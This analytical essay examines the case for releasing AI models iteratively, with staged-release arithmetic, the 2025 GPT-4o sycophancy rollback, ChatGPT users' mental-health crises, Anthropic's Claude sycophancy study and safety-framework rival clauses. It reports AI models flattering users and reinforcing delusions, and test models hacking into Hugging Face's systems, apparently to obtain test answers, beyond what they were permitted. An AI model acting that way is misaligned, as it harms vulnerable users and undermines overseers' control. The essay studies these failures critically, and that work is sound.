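Learning from release works when the resulting harm is visible to the company, attributable to the model, reversible and limited in size. The company must also learn the lesson before the next release. Harms differ greatly in how well they meet the first four conditions, as these rough judgements show.

| Harm | Visible? | Attributable? | Reversible? | Limited? |
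|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that the user notices | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Growing emotional dependence on a chatbot | Rarely | With difficulty | Sometimes | Grows with the number of users |
| A shift in political opinion | Hardly ever | With difficulty | Partly | Grows with the number of users |
| Help with a cyberattack | Often late | Sometimes, from company logs | Partly, since stolen data stays stolen | Not always |
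| Help with making a pathogen | Perhaps only after an outbreak | Perhaps, from company logs | No | No |

Iterative deployment helps most in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom row. Altman draws a similar line. In October 2026 he said that the "world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, as quoted by Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. He also said that it should not accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). So an executive who answers a warning about catastrophe by promising to learn from release is using the argument where Altman, its best-known defender, says it does not apply.

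### Laboratory tests miss real uses

Testers cannot imagine everything that a hundred million people will do with a model, and few critics of OpenAI deny that some faults show up only in public use. But a company learns from a release only about the harm it can see. Users may complain about an absurd answer or post it online, but a user who planned a fraud with the model's help has a good reason to keep quiet.

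Even visible harm may be hard to trace to the model. Imagine that about 10,000 of a chatbot's users go through a mental-health crisis every month whatever the chatbot tells them. By chance alone, that number will typically vary by about 100 from month to month. If a new model pushes another 50 people into crisis, nobody will notice in the total. An extra 500 would stand out, but a bad month for the economy would also cause a noticeable rise. A company can separate the two by giving the new model to a random half of its users, since the economy affects both halves alike. It loses that comparison if it gives everyone the model on the same day.

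The premise is also a weak reason to overrule employees who have already found a fault. If staff report that a chatbot gives dangerous diving advice, a launch might show how many people ask about diving and act on the answers, but the company can fix the fault without knowing that. The company would learn more from a launch if staff objected only that they had had too little time to look for faults.

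Even then, there are other ways to look for dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risks, commented on a draft of the 2023 post at Altman's invitation. The draft said that a gradual transition would let OpenAI learn as much as it could from its deployments. Soares pointed out that researchers can also learn by studying the inner workings of the systems they already have. Altman cut the phrase about learning before publishing the post, but kept the strategy. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI itself listed testing in secure environments, with the model's capabilities restricted, as one way to study dangers it had not yet seen in the world.

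### Small steps keep mistakes small

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its worst new mistake should be only slightly worse than the last model's, and experience with the old model should mostly carry over. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's models fitted this description. Altman had earlier said, in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), that OpenAI used to be able to release a major update every couple of years but would probably have to deploy in finer increments as models became more capable. He added that it was "not super obvious to us yet how to do that".

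Steady progress can still produce a sudden change in a model's abilities. If an attack needs ten steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole attack in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its attempts. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes about 60 per cent. Someone who watched only the individual steps would see a modest improvement.

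The same arithmetic partly supports gradual release. A company with intermediate models at 85 and 90 per cent would have seen the success rate for the whole attack rise to 20 and then 35 per cent, which would have given it some warning. But it could have got that warning from a controlled test of the same models, without giving attackers access to them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, given proper precautions. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he disputes several of OpenAI's assumptions, including the one relevant to small steps, that progress will stay smooth. He thinks several earlier models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, may already have been jumps. He worries most about future jumps, in which models may become able to defeat existing safety methods just as their failures become far more dangerous. OpenAI's own statement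 partly supports him, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

Soares doubts that practice on weak systems addresses the danger at all. The "one shot" problem concerns an AI so powerful that nobody could correct its first serious failure. However many weaker models a company has released by then, it will not have tried that one. Altman's draft said that deploying weaker systems would "avoid" such scenarios, but the published post said only that it would "minimize" them. Soares later commented that the problem requires much more than deploying weak systems and that no leading company was on track to do the rest.

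A defender can answer that practice can be useful without being sufficient. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander sympathetically presented the case that people can prepare better for superintelligence, both technically and politically, if change is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about. Surgeons practise before a difficult operation even though a rehearsal can't fully reproduce it. This is a good reply if the later system's failures resemble the earlier ones. Soares expects it to fail in new ways, and releasing more weaker models can't settle which of them is right.

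Releasing AI in small steps also limits harm only if the company can reverse them. Mowshowitz distinguishes open deployment, in which people download the model, from closed deployment, in which they use it on the company's machines. He argues that a company can responsibly move much faster with closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong. GPT-2's early critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it afterward. Withdrawing a hosted model stops further harm but does not undo the harm already done to users.

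### Society needs time to adapt

The 2023 post argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are still low. This argument has some merit, because legislatures are unlikely to write good rules for a technology that almost nobody has used, and schools cannot easily rethink homework for a chatbot that exists only in a laboratory.

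The premise holds only if society adapts faster than new models arrive. Altman now thinks adaptation is slow. In the August interview, he said he had expected GPT-4 to transform the software industry immediately in 2023, but most people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools (虎嗅网). He welcomed this inertia because it makes the transition smoother. It also means a company cannot make society adapt faster by releasing models faster. If a government takes three years to write and enforce a rule, a company that launches a model every two months will release 18 models before the rule for the first one takes effect.

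Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare what AI needs with the seat belts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial. Many of those protections came decades after the first cars, and many people died on the roads in the meantime. The comparison supports building protections for AI early, and perhaps slowing down until they exist. Altman came close to saying so in July 2026, when he said AI companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development*).

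Society can sometimes adapt to a model without everyone having access to it. Altman wrote in April 2026 that as models become better at cyberattacks, people need to use them quickly to secure critical infrastructure and widely shared software. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, a summary of his speech at a summit in India, reports a similar call for defences across society against the misuse of biological models. Defenders benefit most when they get access before everyone else, which a general release on the first day prevents.

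### Feedback improves the next model

A company that releases a model to learn how to improve the next one must notice a fault, work out its cause, and develop and test a fix before the next model is finished. If this takes six months and new models come out every two months, the company still learns from the release, but the next two models launch with the fault and the fix is ready only when the third is due.

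A company that releases more often to keep its mistakes small has less time to learn from each release. Quick fixes ease this problem for faults that users notice immediately, but not for harm that takes months to develop, such as dependence on a chatbot. For such harm, the company has to slow its releases, keep a long-running trial group, or accept that it will release several models before it has the evidence.

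The company must also choose to use what it learns to improve safety. It can learn how to make the product more popular from the same conversations that reveal dangerous answers, and both kinds of work compete for the same engineers.

### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who helped plan the GPT-2 release, accused the company in 2025 of rewriting that history. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared its lessons at each stage, so GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, not an exception to it. He added that the caution didn't depend on expecting a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it at the time.

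He worried more about the burden of proof. The 2025 statement seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist and to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them, and "otherwise, just keep shipping" (Nolan). Under such a rule, most staff objections would fail automatically, because employees who have had a week to test a model rarely have that much evidence.

The rule would also forbid many justified delays. Suppose that staff see a 5 per cent chance of a harm large enough to justify waiting. If the company faces 20 such decisions and always waits, about 19 of the delays will look pointless afterwards. The GPT-2 delay may have been one of these. Mowshowitz similarly says that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI found out whether they were justified while it could still turn back.

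Altman said in August that the predicted catastrophe had not happened and that people should update their forecasts. They should, but how much depends on how many releases there have been and how similar they were. After 20 major releases without a catastrophe, the chance of one at the next release could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That figure assumes that the next model resembles the previous 20, and the record is weaker evidence if the next model is much more capable.

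Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher of science, would put the burden on the companies. In The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), he called iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure" and imagined a drug company announcing that it would address its drug's known dangers by gradually selling it to the public. His comparison weakens the case for iterative deployment less than he suggests. Drug companies learn from people who take their products, in trials that usually start small and grow, and they keep collecting evidence after approval. But those trials have volunteers who know the risks, a comparison group, and a regulator who can refuse the next stage, all of which an ordinary product launch lacks.

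OpenAI has not always taken the position that Brundage feared. Altman's *Our principles* promises to err on the side of caution when the company is uncertain and to relax restrictions as evidence accumulates, so whoever wants to relax them must supply the evidence. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was bringing in independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research to evaluate its models. Their work would help staff whose warnings need a second opinion, if it is done before launch.

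### The risk of a larger jump

One reply to these critics is that holding models back can be dangerous too. If a company improves its models in private for two years, the public will eventually get two years of progress at once. Neither the company nor anyone else will have practised on the models in between, and faults that might have appeared one at a time will appear together.

A footnote to the 2023 post, reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, makes a related argument about development. Many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for powerful AI to arrive soon but improve slowly. One reason was "compute overhang", the computing power that builds up while nobody is using it to train the most advanced systems. The more that builds up, the larger the improvement in the next system could be.

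These are reasons to avoid long gaps between releases, so they are stronger against people who would stop releases indefinitely than against employees who ask for a few more weeks. If a company launches a model every two months and delays one by a month, the public gets at most three months of progress at once instead of two. Compute overhang matters even less here, because the company can keep using its computers during the delay. It can also keep the public informed while it waits by publishing test results, demonstrating the model or letting a small group use it.

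### A fault in one conversation in 100,000

Nolan noted that the 2025 statement did not mention "staged deployment". It did say that OpenAI might restrict future models to trusted users or a constrained setting, but only if their risks became unacceptable.

A hypothetical example shows the value of the first stage. A product has 100 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful. A tenth of the harmed users report what happened, and the company needs 20 reports to recognise the fault. The fix takes another four days, while people keep using the product.

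With a full release, there are 1,000 harmful conversations and 100 reports a day. The company recognises the fault in about five hours and fixes it four days later, after 4,200 harmful conversations. If the company releases the product to a random 1 per cent of users instead, there are ten harmful conversations and one report a day. It takes 20 days to recognise the fault and four more to fix it, but only 240 harmful conversations occur.

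To see why, let *N* be the number of conversations a day, *p* the fraction that are harmful, *q* the share of harmed users who report it, *k* the number of reports needed and *d* the days a fix takes. Recognising the fault takes *k*/(*Npq*) days, so the total number of harmful conversations is

*Np* × (*k*/(*Npq*) + *d*) = *k*/*q* + *Npd*.

Discovering the fault takes *k*/*q*, or 200, harmful conversations, however many people have the product. The rest of the harm occurs while the company works on the fix, and it grows in proportion to the size of the release.

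| Share of users | Days to recognise the fault | Days until the fix | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4,200 |
| 10% | 2 | 6 | 600 |
| 1% | 20 | 24 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 204 | 204 |

A company in a hurry should consider releasing to a tenth of its users first (the second row), which prevents 3,600 of the 4,200 harmful conversations and makes the other users wait six days. Starting with 1 per cent prevents only another 360 and makes nearly everyone wait 24 days. At 0.1 per cent, the company waits more than half a year to prevent 36 more.

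The length of a stage matters as much as its size. If the company releases to 1 per cent for a week and then opens the product to everyone on a date it has already announced, it will have about seven reports by then, too few to recognise the fault. The first week produces 70 harmful conversations. After the wider launch, the other 13 reports it needs arrive within a few hours, during which there are another 130 harmful conversations, and 4,000 more occur during the four days it takes to fix the fault. The total is 4,200, the same as if the company had launched to everyone on the first day.

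This is why a roll-out on a fixed timetable, like the one behind Bard's "experiment" label, gives less protection than it seems to. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI separately restricted the model's most dangerous cyber capabilities. A first stage lasting only days can reveal common faults, but it is unlikely to reveal rare ones, especially those that affect people unlike the first users, such as lonely teenagers.

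Releasing to everyone looks best when the company can roll back quickly. If it can restore the old version within an hour of recognising the fault, a full release does harm in about 242 conversations, almost the same as the 1 per cent release with its four-day fix. But the totals are this close only if users report the harm immediately. If reports arrive 30 days late, a full release with a one-hour rollback produces more than 30,000 harmful conversations before the company acts, compared with 540 for the 1 per cent release, even with its four-day fix.

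When harms are hidden, a small release is safe but reveals little. If only one harmed user in 1,000 reports the harm, the 1 per cent release needs 2,000 days to produce 20 reports. A full release needs 20 days, but 24,000 harmful conversations occur before the company fixes the fault. If the company's staff and automatic filters can find half of the harmful conversations, the 1 per cent release reveals the fault in four days, and only 80 harmful conversations occur before it is fixed. Searching for harm therefore helps more here than adding users, though some harms, such as a change in someone's political opinions, may not be visible in a single conversation.

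### Where the argument conflicts with competition

The argument for iterative deployment therefore usually favours a staged release, which is slower. According to the commercial form of the competition argument, speed may decide who wins. An executive can hold both views if a few days at 10 per cent are enough for the company to learn what it needs and too short for a rival to gain much. But an executive who believes that a 24-day delay would be ruinous cannot also promise to wait 24 days for evidence. If the launch date arrives before the evidence, the executive has to set aside one of the two reasons, and should be able to tell staff in advance which one.

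The reasons also weaken each other's premises. If rivals are about to release comparable models anyway, as the competition argument assumes, society will adapt to those models whether or not this company launches, and won't face a sudden jump after a long period without releases. The company's own release then adds less to public understanding. And if release speeds up the race, everyone has less time to learn. The 2023 post listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT did more to set off a race in the industry than to provide safety lessons, and that a company that releases its models as soon as they are ready encourages others to do the same.

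Learning was not always OpenAI's reason for considering a release. On 1 October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, Altman emailed the board to propose that the company publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) reproduced the email, which came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. The motive Altman gave was purely competitive, but the email concerns one proposal and does not show what motivated later launches.

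Mowshowitz suspects that iterative deployment is "primarily a business case" and that the safety case happens to support the same policy for now. The safety case may still be right. To find out which consideration determines a company's choices, one has to look at decisions where the two conflict, such as when the evidence is late and the launch date is close. He would accept iterative deployment only if a company also uses it "to figure out when to stop". A company that was releasing in order to learn would sometimes stop at the first stage because of what it had learned.

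At DealBook, Altman defended learning from reality but also complained about the AI race. "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," he said, and he called for more caution (Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). These positions are compatible if caution means smaller first stages and longer waits for results. But an executive who switches between learning and competition as reasons for release can answer every request for delay, whatever the staff have found. Staff who ask for more testing can be told that the company can only learn by releasing. If they then propose releasing to 1 per cent of users and waiting for the results, they can be told that rivals will not wait. Either answer might be sound in a particular case.

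## What companies learned after release, and at what cost

If the argument for iterative deployment is right, public use should reveal faults that testing missed, and the company should fix them before they do much damage. The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, about the update and the users who came to harm that year.

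### How the update passed its tests

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In this update, the model not only complimented users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI traced the fault to training. For this update's reinforcement learning, engineers added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

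Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the few that did best on intelligence and safety tests. The company then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

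HH did less well with Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tests each version by talking to it. One member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI said, more mildly, that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack without naming it in the review. Neither account includes a tester asking for a delay, but OpenAI did consider withholding the update because of the testers' comments.

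OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether a model would help malicious users, so HH could pass all of them however much it flattered people.

OpenAI said it launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It did not cite rivals or the need to learn from release in its accounts. Its executives had evidence in favour of the launch but misread it.

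### Why the user trial was misleading

Good trial results are reassuring about a fault only if that fault makes good results less likely. Flattery makes them more likely, because people enjoy it.

Suppose that one update in ten makes a model flatter users too much, and that trials go well for 90 per cent of these updates and 60 per cent of sound ones. A good trial result then raises the chance that an update has this fault from 10 to about 14 per cent, because it multiplies the odds by 90/60, from 1:9 to 1:6.

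In an invented example, expert testers say that 60 per cent of flattering updates and 15 per cent of sound ones feel off. Hearing that comment about an update multiplies the odds that it is flattering by four, from 1:6 to 4:6, or a 40 per cent chance. For any fault that users enjoy, the testers' vague unease is better evidence than the users' approval. OpenAI weighed the two and went with the users.

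A larger trial would have made things worse, since it would only have made the company more confident that people liked HH. The A/B test was in effect the first stage of a staged release, but it did not protect anyone, because the company measured whether users liked HH and not whether it flattered them.

### From roll-out to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

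The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company noticed the fault within two days, knew which update had caused it and could withdraw that update, which is close to what defenders of iterative deployment promise. It is less clear why the public objected to a model that trial users had liked. Perhaps people enjoy a compliment and see that it is worthless only when they find that everyone else has received it too. Those who complained may also have been unusual, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users.

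The rollback also solved less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reported that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company that plans to rely on rollback needs an earlier version that it would be content to keep, and the more it has improved the product since then, the more it loses by going back.

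### What staff knew and what release added

| Question | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Did HH flatter too much? | Model Behavior's testers thought it felt off | Users said so, with many examples |
| How bad was it? | OpenAI had only impressions | Within two days OpenAI judged it unacceptable |
| What caused it? | OpenAI did not know | Engineers blamed mainly the weight given to user feedback |
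| Could OpenAI measure it? | Work on a test had begun, but the release process had none | OpenAI sped up the work and added the test |

OpenAI learned from the public how strongly people would object. Engineers found the cause by examining how they had trained HH. They could have done this before the launch if the testers' comments had prompted them to look. They also could have built a test without the public's help.

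The launch mainly gave OpenAI enough evidence to settle an internal disagreement. Pausing for a week or two to investigate would have done little harm by comparison. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks, and it had expected this one to be so subtle that it did not announce the update in advance.

OpenAI's most important change was a promise to block launches over behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, and said it would publish the known limitations of even small updates. Under these rules, the testers' unease about HH could have stopped the launch. But somebody still has to decide how much unease justifies blocking one, and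 that will be hardest when users love the new version.

### Harm that took longer to notice

OpenAI noticed the flattery in two days but took months to understand what was happening to some distressed users. In March 2025, before the HH update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar".

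These people were not complaining. Someone who believes that a chatbot has shown him a hidden truth is likely to press thumbs-up, so he would have appeared satisfied in OpenAI's usual signals. The evidence was in the company's own records, but its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

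By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The true number is probably higher, since these are only the cases two reporters could find, but ChatGPT may not have caused every crisis. Few of the cases can be blamed on HH alone, because it was public for only a few days and the Times describes harm throughout the spring and summer.

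Employees had warned about this kind of harm five years earlier. In 2020 Replika was using an OpenAI model to run chatbot companions, and some users said they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model on questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI knew from her warning what to look for, though not which update would cause trouble.

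A fairly small study had also found a warning sign before the update. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 other people to use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the finding does not prove that heavy use caused the harm. It was still a reason to be wary of HH, since its trial had shown that people came back to it more often. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits are a less reliable sign of usefulness when some people treat the chatbot as their only friend.

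ChatGPT had been public for nearly two years before OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment. The company learned more about the subject from a month-long study of 981 people than from all that public use, because the researchers asked participants how they were doing.

### What OpenAI's later figures show

In August 2025, five months after the emails, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and more likely to challenge delusions. In October, it improved the model again and published its first estimates of how many users were in trouble. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

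| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fall in poor answers, real use | Fall in poor answers against GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Planning or intending suicide | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

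Any group of 800 million people includes many in distress, so these counts do not show how many users ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI did not estimate how many it had helped or harmed. The percentages are also uncertain, because a small error rate can greatly distort the result when a sign is rare. Suppose that 700 users in a million, or 0.07 per cent, show signs of psychosis or mania. A program that finds 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. If OpenAI simply counted the flags, it would report 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true share. It can correct for this only if it knows how often its program is wrong.

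The improvement looks real, but its size depends on the measure. The automated scores rose most, partly because the older models were bound to score poorly. OpenAI had built the new tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases those models handled badly, as it explained in an addendum to GPT-5's system card. The clinicians found a smaller gain, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. On their difficult cases, the new model still gave poor answers 48 to 61 per cent as often as GPT-4o, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

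OpenAI needed real conversations to make these estimates, and it based some of its new tests on them, but it did not need hundreds of millions of users. At a rate of 0.07 per cent, a trial with 100,000 people would include about 70 each week who showed signs of psychosis or mania, enough for clinicians to read their conversations and see how the chatbot responded. The trial would have to include ordinary users, not only volunteers who enjoy testing software.

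Applying the lesson also made OpenAI less popular with some users, who found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI had already gone wrong once that year by relying on the number of people who returned each day, though a friendlier chatbot need not be sycophantic and a company can attract users by making its product more useful.

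OpenAI has kept adding protections. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It then let adults name a trusted person whom it can alert if the user seems to be in danger. Outside evaluations before release still concentrate on other risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and scheming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) discusses users' well-being mainly as a subject for advisory groups. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents families, announced three more lawsuits alleging harm, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

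### A model that improved because of real conversations

Anthropic's work on its Claude models is a better example of the benefits of learning from public use. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations, narrowed them to about 639,000 different users, and found roughly 38,000 people asking what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader then judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view under pressure, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

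Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. For instance, it might agree that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. People argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and it was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations in which they did so, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Some users criticised its first answer, and others gave it a lot of one-sided detail.

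Anthropic wrote artificial conversations that followed these patterns and trained its next models on them. It then tested the new models by giving them the openings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and having them continue as if the earlier answers were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

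Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. A Claude model also did the grading, although staff checked some of its verdicts. Even so, the researchers learned something specific from real users that would have been hard to guess in a laboratory, and used it to write better training data. This differs from HH because Anthropic measured whether the answers were frank, whereas OpenAI had measured whether users liked them.

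Researchers could have learned this, too, from fewer people than a full public release provides. To estimate a rate of 25 per cent to within three percentage points, they need about 800 conversations. Relationship advice made up about 0.7 per cent of all the conversations, so they would have had to sample about 110,000 conversations to find that many. Learning it after release meant that roughly 1,100 people in the sample had already received sycophantic advice about their relationships. Most of them probably came to little harm, but Anthropic does not know what they did next.

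### Accidents that happen before release

A company can learn from users only about models it has released. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

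The main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in public products. No amount of public use of its products would have shown the company how the prototype behaved, or how Sol behaved without its safeguards.

OpenAI had earlier warnings from inside the company. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that a team noticed models reaching the internet in late May when they were not allowed to, and that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later admitted that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. As with HH, people at the company had noticed something wrong before the damage was done, and others judged it was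 not serious enough to stop for.

OpenAI also said it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, because it had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. It later extended the monitoring.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both reported similar accidents in which their models hacked real systems during testing before release. European rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the breach, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

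Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a conclusion more favourable to release, saying that no company would solve AI safety by working in secret and that every defender needs broad access to AI. His staff had used openly available models to investigate the attack. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable tools, but it does not depend on observing how the public uses them. The incident also complicates the case employees make for holding a model back, because an unreleased model can still harm people outside the company.

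If an executive answers a warning about such a model by promising to learn from its release, the evidence will come too late. Experience with the public version of an earlier model is only a partial guide, because that version runs with safeguards that researchers may switch off.

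## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

An AI company's safety framework sets out how strong the safeguards on its public models must be. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks to include rival clauses, which are provisions that let a company change its safeguards because of what competitors do. An executive who cites competition in a dispute with staff can then point to company policy.

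### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies if another leading developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical abilities in an area that OpenAI tracks, such as cyberattacks, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a system could greatly raise the risk of severe harm and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk, which is close to the replacement claim. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

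OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentioned relaxing safeguards only if a rival releases a high-risk system. The framework itself also allows this if a rival has developed such a system but kept it private. That is a much weaker reason to relax safeguards, because attackers may never get to use a private system.

In other respects the clause is narrow. If a rival released a model that could help with cyberattacks without adequate safeguards, that would not let OpenAI relax its protections against biological weapons. The clause also does not mention shortening tests, which staff objected to with GPT-4o. OpenAI rates how much a model helps with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model cannot lower the rating of OpenAI's own.

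The clause's main weakness is that OpenAI can also take rivals into account outside it. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's conditions do not apply to that judgment. The group could find modest safeguards sufficient because rivals already offer something similar, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, which might reveal that rivals' products had influenced the decision.

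Critics saw the clause as a warning. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions. The clause does show that OpenAI expected to want an exception, but it doesn't prove Marcus right about the company's motives, since a company that ignored safety would have no need to limit its own exceptions.

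### When weaker safeguards add danger

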